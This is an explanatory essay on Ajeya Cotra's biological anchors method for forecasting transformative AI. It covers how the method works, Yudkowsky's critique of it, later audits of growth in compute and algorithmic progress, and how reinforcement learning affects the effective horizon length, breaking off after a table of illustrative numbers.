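# Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework after reinforcement learning and inference scaling

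## How did the 2020 report turn brain comparisons into a date?

The biological anchors framework is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence might transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed it between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it that September on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI model, using the human brain and evolution as reference points. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Her median date was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, ranks the report as the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s but no longer treats a date in the 2050s as plausible.

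The method assumes that what a model can do depends mainly on how much computation went into training it. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to its scores, and they let trained models reason at length before answering. If these practices mean that training computation no longer predicts what a model can do, more accurate inputs will not fix the forecast.

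Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster. The economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, she told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an episode of his podcast. For the calculation, she narrowed this to a single trained model, general enough that copies of it running everywhere would speed up growth that much.

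Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to decide what to fund. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and the organisation wanted to know whether there was a good case for that. If there was, more money would go to reducing risks from AI, and grant-makers could bet on particular institutions and techniques. If the technology was at least thirty years off, Cotra told Filan, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better.

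In the 1990s, writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had already used brain comparisons to forecast AI. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put the date between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out a large expense, the search for a program that would let such a computer do what a brain does. In machine learning that search is training, and most of her report is about its cost.

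The date is therefore the year the training run becomes affordable. A transformative system could arrive later if developers lack the data or simulated environments to train it, or sooner if several specialised models can together do the work Cotra assumed a single model would do.

### The formula

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training shows the network examples, or has it attempt tasks, and adjusts the parameters in light of the results. The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total as

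**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

Here P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. H is the length of experience in one data point, so H × K × P^α is the total experience in training. F is the number of operations the model performs per unit of experience.

The unit of experience is the subjective second, the time a model takes to process what a human would process in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, repeats Cotra's example in a 2022 summary of the report. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that runs a thousand times as many operations per second as the brain, but also reads a thousand times as fast, has the same F as the brain.

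To set F, Cotra used her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten operations, which gives a central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated processing internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron's internal processing would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synaptic firing to dominate the total. Many people find this argument too simple for an organ as impressive as the brain, and Cotra acknowledged to Filan that how much one trusts the figure depends on one's taste for this kind of argument.

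She then raised it by a factor of ten. A transformative model could do without some of what a brain does, which might reduce the computation it needs tenfold, but human artefacts tend to be about a hundred times less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are compared with eyes. The result is a central value for F of about 10¹⁶. Because the brain is the same in every year, this adjustment is the only part of the estimate of F that reflects the quality of AI designs in 2020. Cotra acknowledged that somebody could have made the basic argument in 1950 and reached the same number. To address this, she made the distribution around F so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would barely change it.

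Cotra derived the parameter count, P, from F. In ordinary networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations per forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). She judged that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough to keep up with a human, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and even fighter pilots need around 100 milliseconds to react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per second for each parameter. She settled on about 30, and dividing F by that gives a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

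K and α describe how the need for data grows with model size. Cotra's central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data points. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues of language models with up to a billion parameters. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 soon extended the pattern to 175 billion, but the model she had in mind was more than a thousand times larger than that. Size also enters the formula twice, through F and through the data needed to train P parameters. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore changes the estimated training compute about sixtyfold.

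Cotra worked through a small example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning to play well takes a person hours, and she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model sized between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹, and used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- Experience: 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3,600 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds, or some seven million years of play
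- Computation: 2.3 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹¹ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(The printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her answer follows from 3 × 10⁹.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, the run would cost about $200 million. Cotra thought this explained why nobody had yet built such a model, since a fast learner of video games is not worth $200 million. The explanation is consistent with her framework but supports it only weakly, because any theory on which such a model is hard to build also predicts that nobody would have built one.

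With the central values for a transformative model, and the same K and α, the formula gives roughly 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of H. The remaining step is to choose a value for H.

### Effective horizon length

H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed during training to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra gave Filan a series of examples. A language model guesses the next word and learns at once how good the guess was. A program may play the strategy game StarCraft for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student may spend an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer. An animal lives for years before it either reproduces or fails to. Each of these counts as one data point, and the later ones take far more experience to collect.

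Noisy feedback is different from a long horizon. If a teacher marked only one picture in a hundred, an image classifier would need more pictures, but it could still process them all in parallel. Cotra was willing to assume that existing models already reflected a typical amount of noise, but not a typical horizon, because horizons had been growing. Systems that played Atari games in 2015 looked roughly seven seconds ahead, and by 2020 the systems for the complex video games StarCraft and Dota looked five to ten minutes ahead.

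She considered anything from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years, to be plausible. The bottom of the range is close to the shortest-horizon problems on which developers already trained models. The top exceeds the time that a human in the ancestral environment needed to grow up and have children. Cotra cut this span into three ranges, and within each she treated every factor of ten as equally likely:

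- **Short:** 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours
- **Long:** 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about one year

Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, its nine orders of magnitude of uncertainty carry over to the training compute estimate. Cotra called H "currently my biggest source of uncertainty".

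Cotra's case for long horizons begins with how much more experience machines need than people to learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 took in about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person at nearly every language-based job. But to speed up the whole economy within a few years, a model would have to master unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that good by hand, because the standard one, stochastic gradient descent, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. She expected them to rely on meta-learning instead, using stochastic gradient descent to search for a model that learns more efficiently.

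Evolution is the known precedent for such a search. Natural selection shaped the ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years, by favoring variants that helped animals survive and breed. So, by default, telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of subjective experience. This claim concerns the length of one data point and does not imply that training must repeat all of evolution's computation, which Cotra treated as a separate and less likely hypothesis.

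The analogy is little more than a starting point, and Cotra used it that way. She thought models with short horizons could probably take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. A model that answers customer calls, for instance, spends much of its training learning to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word. She also listed ways researchers might shorten the horizon of other tasks, such as having people reward promising intermediate steps. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence and can then write a whole essay without training on complete essays. He says the report's technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

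Real tasks mix skills that operate over different timescales, and the average is very sensitive to the mixture. In one toy model, Cotra assigned a fraction q of the training data to behaviour on the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2, but 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Cotra had no measurements for choosing between these values, and told Filan in 2021 that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly.

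### Six anchors and their weights

A biological anchor is a quantity from nature used to estimate how much computation is needed to train a transformative model. Cotra used six. Three of them, the "neural network" anchors, each combine one of the three horizon ranges with a model somewhat larger than the brain. She calculated the medians by combining whole probability distributions, and they are between two and twenty times lower than the results of simply multiplying the central values.

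| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ (adjusted) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale model, H up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale model, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
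| Long horizon | Brain-scale model, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to become a fully productive adult, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP, because AI models need far more data than a person and because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

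The last factor of ten came from an argument about markets. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If a transformative model could be trained for that little, some company would presumably have done it already. Cotra therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She told Filan that people who expected transformative AI within a few years had objected to this step, saying she was giving markets too much credit and all but excluding their view in advance.

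For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any moment. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She had spent the least time on this hypothesis, and she thought engineers could improve on natural selection in obvious ways, such as using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness.

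The genome anchor does use the formula, but with only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the number of bytes of information in human DNA. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible arrangement of a brain. Cotra used the video-game example to argue against it. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, and if learning to learn games required only that many parameters, the experiment would cost less than $3 million, but researchers had tried meta-learning and had not got that far.

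Each weight is Cotra's judgement of how likely it is that the workable training run needing the least compute would look roughly as that anchor describes. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as the naive default and put 80% on that much compute or less being enough. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she could imagine researchers cutting a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, but found a cut of five or six harder to believe. Most of the criticism she received concerned these weights, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise. She told Filan that weighting every anchor equally barely moved the median date but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five to ten years.

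### From a requirement to a year

All of these amounts assume training with the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given level of performance every two to three years, a rate that later data showed was too slow.

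For each year, the model compares the computation a developer could buy with the computation needed to train a transformative model. Take a rough calculation for 2050. If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, twelve halvings of the price raise that to about 4 × 10²⁰. Ten doublings raise spending from $1 billion to about $1 trillion, roughly the model's ceiling, which would then buy 4 × 10³² FLOP. If better algorithms have also halved the requirement ten times, this is equivalent to 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about ten times the medium-horizon median, but far short of the 10³⁸ for long horizons. Anchors with medians below this amount carry 65% of the weight, but each spreads over many orders of magnitude, so part of their probability lies above it. The full model gives a probability of about 47% for 2050.

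Repeating the comparison for every year produces a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The probabilities for early years are the most sensitive to the assumed trends. When Cotra removed algorithmic progress from her spreadsheet during the interview with Filan, the probability for 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. When she raised current spending from $1 billion to $100 billion, the chance within five years rose from 3% to 10%.

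Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision, and she considered medians as early as 2040 or as late as 2080 defensible. She expected the model to overstate the chances in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles would cause delay, and to understate them in the long term, when researchers would probably have found easier routes. Her final probability for 2036, as she recalled it in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), was about 15%, somewhat above the 10% Karnofsky had proposed in 2016.

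## Which inputs proved wrong, and was Yudkowsky right to reject the method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought that correcting Cotra's inputs could not fix her forecast. He made the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with several forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability in all areas, ending with Open Philanthropy.

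### Yudkowsky's argument

The dialogue begins with earlier attempts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and strong AI to arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. A later, unnamed forecaster thought Moravec had measured the wrong quantity and instead estimated the computation evolution had used to produce the brain, about 10⁴³ operations. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky thought both later forecasts had changed the quantity being estimated but repeated Moravec's mistake. He also noted that a date of 2050, published in 2020, fits Platt's law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

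Yudkowsky accepted that past failures justify only some suspicion of a new attempt, so his case rests mainly on his explanation of what the method gets wrong. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently. A brain completes a perceptual task in about a hundred sequential steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. He thought comparing computation sounds more sensible than comparing watts only because people know less about how either system turns computation into intelligence.

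Yudkowsky then argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot available hardware on a graph, but without the other two, he argued, they can't say when the rising supply will meet the falling requirement.

Cotra's model did assume that the computation required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would switch to a different method, which might not even have the parameters she was estimating, rather than make the same method a little more efficient each year. In 2007 the leading entry for Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings averaged 107 models, because nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results. A forecaster at that time could not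 have known that training very large networks would become the standard way to do it.

He argued that if the steady halving time were right, a developer using only techniques from before 2017 should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. He thought this absurd, and later measurements support him. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in GPT-2, with the LSTM, the design it displaced. They estimated that at 2017 levels of computation, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much as a Transformer to perform equally well, a jump that the steady halving time had obscured.

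### A bound or an estimate?

Near the end of the dialogue, the fictional Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky cannot claim both that the calculation is uninformative about AGI and that it errs in a known direction. If it errs towards late dates, it at least provides a "soft upper bound", a date by which AGI will probably have arrived. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He replies that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own separate view of AI.

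Showing that some inputs were wrong takes different evidence from showing that Yudkowsky was right to reject the method. If transformative AI arrived earlier than the framework forecast, that would support Yudkowsky's rejection, but it could also happen if the method were informative and a few inputs were wrong.

Karnofsky defended the report as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. He argued that once developers can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably do so or find a cheaper way, so a new method can only bring the date forward. Cotra had written much the same. Karnofsky also thought Moravec deserved more credit, because his 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 compared well with the usual assumption that AI was nowhere close.

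Yudkowsky had already answered in the dialogue that the bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

So far Karnofsky has been closer to right than Yudkowsky on this point. In his 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced them, though he counts the arrival of models that reason at length as a real change in trend. He credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better well before the 2050s. The first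 seems to be happening, though Yudkowsky considered it the less likely of the two.

However, this defence cannot justify the low probabilities that Cotra gave for the 2020s and early 2030s, because an upper bound is compatible with any earlier date. She weighed the reasons her model's dates might be too late against the reasons they might be too early, and decided to treat the model as a rough central estimate, so it is fair to judge her numbers on that basis.

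### What the growth data show

Alexander based his audit of the inputs on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model lets AI speed up its own development. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic gains, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which matches the forecast for effective compute only by coincidence. Algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year, while the forecasters had assumed about 1.3.

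Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. She left out the growing length of training runs, which made her forecast for physical compute somewhat low. But algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra based her initial estimate of algorithmic progress on one 2020 study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet, the 2012 winner of a contest to label pictures from the ImageNet database. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which implies that the computation required halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative models, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers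 could work directly on a narrow benchmark like ImageNet but couldn't measure progress on a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Both steps lowered the number. The study accounts for the larger part of the error, since even 1.7 is well below 3. Alexander attributes this to the age of the task, because researchers had already made the easy improvements at AlexNet's level but still had plenty to find at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, later objected that she had entered it as a single value rather than a range, which would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

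GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the distance still to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. That leads to 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above Cotra's median for medium horizons. If effective compute grows g times a year, covering the distance takes 12 / log₁₀ g years:

- At 3.6 times a year, 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, which gives about 2042.
- At 10.7 times a year, 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years, which gives about 2032.

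Cotra's median was ten years later than the first of these dates, mainly because growth slows in her model. After 2025, her projections for spending, prices and algorithms give combined growth of only 2.2 to 2.6 times a year. At a constant 2.5, twelve orders of magnitude take thirty years. She also set ceilings on all three trends and gave 35% of her weight to possibilities that typically need far more than 10³⁵ FLOP. Crox's own post compared growth of about 12 times a year with about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's model. Davidson's rate is closer to Cotra's long-run rate than 3.6 is.

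The ceilings also limit how much a better growth rate would have changed Cotra's forecast. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed algorithms to lower the compute requirement by at most three orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over six years. Physical compute would then have to reach 3 × 10³¹ FLOP without further algorithmic gains, which would happen around 2035 if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year.

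Alexander concludes that correcting two parameters, or even algorithmic progress alone, would have made the forecast look prescient, and he cites Crox's revised date of 2030. Crox's calculation supports this only in part. The new growth rates moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his estimate that AI systems in 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the assumed training requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. That estimate is a judgement about how close AI already was and does not come from Epoch's growth data.

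### Is algorithmic progress a single number?

The audit treats "3 times a year" as a measured fact. The figure rests largely on Epoch's finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. A related estimate is that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000 came from. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at an easy level of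 performance to 29 times at a harder one.

A second improvement also matters more in larger training runs. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the balance in 2022. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined factor of 3.5 on a small model, while earlier studies credit the Transformer with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

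If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the starting point. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger ones. Algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first Transformer. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, when the Transformer was already standard, so the switch to it, the largest item in the historical total, does not lower them. Scale dependence would also mean that if spending on computation slows, measured algorithmic progress will probably slow with it, so the two growth rates are not independent.

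Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post written partly in reply, points out that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP but the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also leave out better training data, which the post describes as a major source of progress, and the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so the improvement can't be explained by scale but can be explained by better data. The post does not endorse 3 times a year or any other exact figure. Its best guess, for all kinds of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

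*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, gives a much lower estimate because it counts only changes to the core learning method. It finds less than a tenfold gain since 2018 beyond the Transformer itself, or about 30% a year, which is the rate Cotra assumed. The essay tests its account on nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computation, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Its author, who disclaims expertise, guesses that the 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

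A forecast should count compute saved by better data the same as compute saved by a better network, as long as the savings carry over to the work a transformative model would do. Savings from data chosen to raise scores on particular tests may not carry over. Cotra discounted the ImageNet result for this reason, and the worry is still reasonable even though her final figure was probably too low.

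The table repeats the twelve-orders calculation with each rate, holding the growth of physical compute at 3.6 times a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Core learning methods only, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 17.9 | 2038 |
| 2 | Low end of the range in Epoch AI's post | 14.0 | 2034 |
| 3 | Astral Codex Ten's audit | 11.7 | 2032 |
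| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's post | 7.7 | 2028 |
| 50 | High end of the same range | 5.3 | 2025 |

Every row gives a date well before 2052, so the finding that Cotra's assumed growth was too slow does not depend on the figure of 3. But the dates span thirteen years, so the audit does little to establish the right one. In the last row, developers would have passed 10³⁵ FLOP in 2025 without producing a transformative model, so either that growth rate is too high or the requirement is too low. All the rows also depend on physical compute continuing to grow at its recent pace, and Crox expected the cost to slow that growth after about 2030.

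### The dispute of December 2025

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that long timelines and low estimates of risk had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding and crowded out sounder views. He used Cotra's report as his main example on timelines and asked for evidence against his claim. In the discussion, he described his 2021 critique as "clearly correct in retrospect".

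Several people replied that the organisation had not made grants as though AI were thirty years away. Karnofsky wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed enough to justify urgent action, and that he had spent much time on what to do if only three, five or ten years remained. He now put the chance above 50% by about 2031, whereas in 2021 he had put it at 50% by 2060.

Whether Cotra's dates were too late is still unsettled, because no AI has yet made the economy grow ten times faster. Other forecasters at the time expected slower progress than she did. One commenter in the thread recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, predicted in 2022 that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer to the actual cost.

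Another participant compared Cotra's median date with one Yudkowsky had bet on. Yudkowsky had avoided formal forecasts, but in 2017 he made a not very serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. The participant reckoned that Yudkowsky would prove closer if AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037, and gave this a 55% chance. Yudkowsky answered that his real position had been "I don't know", and that he had called Cotra's dates too late only because people insisted he name a direction.

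The fullest defence of the method came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees. He called it the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches that have been tried". He agreed that the 2020 dates were too late, but blamed the failure to account for AI speeding up AI research, whereas Alexander blames algorithmic progress. The assumption that troubled him most was that human artefacts lag behind their natural counterparts by roughly the same factor in every field. The evidence for it was an eight-page document, and he wanted more comparisons, from several periods, before trusting it.

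Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what the biology contributed if the same method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suspected that people started from an intuition and looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky's complaint applies most strongly to the training requirement, which nobody has measured and which Crox had to replace to reach 2030. It applies less to Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices, which turned out to be close.

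## Has reinforcement learning made training as costly as long horizons implied?

Effective horizon length was the most uncertain part of Cotra's training requirement, and she changed her mind about it within two years. In her 2022 update she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier estimate for 2036 was 15%. She calculated that raising it to 35% meant that what she had learned since was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

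### Why Cotra moved to shorter horizons

Her largest change was to require less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI. If human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made their field move ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

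The lower bar weakened Cotra's main argument for long horizons, that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that training such a learner would be cheaper than she had thought. But a model can speed up AI research by working on problems close to its training data, and code is plentiful. Code also records most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out some of the thinking and experiments that produced it. Efficient learners could come later, with help from these cruder models.

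She therefore gave significant weight to what she called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her short-horizon anchor had a median of 32 seconds, so a one-second horizon cuts the compute requirement about thirtyfold, from 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. Cotra thought developers would probably still apply reinforcement learning (RL) to such a model, but she assumed that this stage would need many orders of magnitude less data than the original training.

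Two other changes concerned money. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). She had also assumed that spending and research progress would follow fixed trends, although profitable AI products would attract more investment and AI systems would take over parts of the research.

DeepMind's Chinchilla study, by contrast, implied that a model of a given size needs more data than Cotra had assumed. Since she based her model's size on the brain, more data meant more computation. A commenter objected that a better training method can only make the forecast date earlier. The two conclusions differ because the computation required rises if model size is held fixed but falls if performance is held fixed.

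Cotra's latest public estimate is much shorter. She now works at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and based the estimate on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to her summary, the assessors found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation probably explains most of why the faster pace has continued.

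In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping researchers for this to happen. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so she put the present figure at about ten. She wrote, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year."

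That is a conditional extrapolation, whereas in 2020 and 2022 she gave median dates. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Cotra did not see the unredacted report.

### Why reinforcement learning looks long-horizon

When Cotra proposed GPT-N, developers trained language models almost entirely by pretraining, in which a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Since 2024 they have added large amounts of RL. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each of which may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a program scores the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. On agent tasks, an attempt also includes actions such as running commands and editing files, and the score may depend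 on whether the finished software passes its tests.

A complete attempt at a task, or episode, can be very long. Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. He guesses that OpenAI's o3 used around a million on each software task that would take a person about an hour and a half. Spreading GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens over Cotra's 3,000 years of reading gives about three tokens per subjective second. At that rate, a mathematics problem lasts a little over an hour and a software task nearly four days, both within Cotra's medium range. If every data point were that long, training would take between 12,000 and a million times as much computation as training on the same number of single tokens.

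Most data points are still single tokens, though, and the Cotra report of 2020 has a formula for such mixtures. If a model learns from N data points of length one and M data points of length L, then:

**H = (N + M × L) / (N + M)**

Cotra gave the example of a simulated body that must learn to control its limbs and also discover that it earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the limbs is complicated and takes a great many short data points. "Keep going left" is so simple that a few long data points might be enough to teach it, in which case the average length stays close to one step.

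The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Each row has 10¹³ one-token data points from pretraining, plus some number of RL episodes of 10⁵ tokens each, or about nine subjective hours.

| RL episodes (invented) | RL tokens relative to pretraining | Average horizon | In subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | One-tenth | 1.1 tokens | 0.4 seconds |
| 10⁹ | 10 times | 11 tokens | 4 seconds |
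| 10¹¹ | 1,000 times | 990 tokens | 5.5 minutes |

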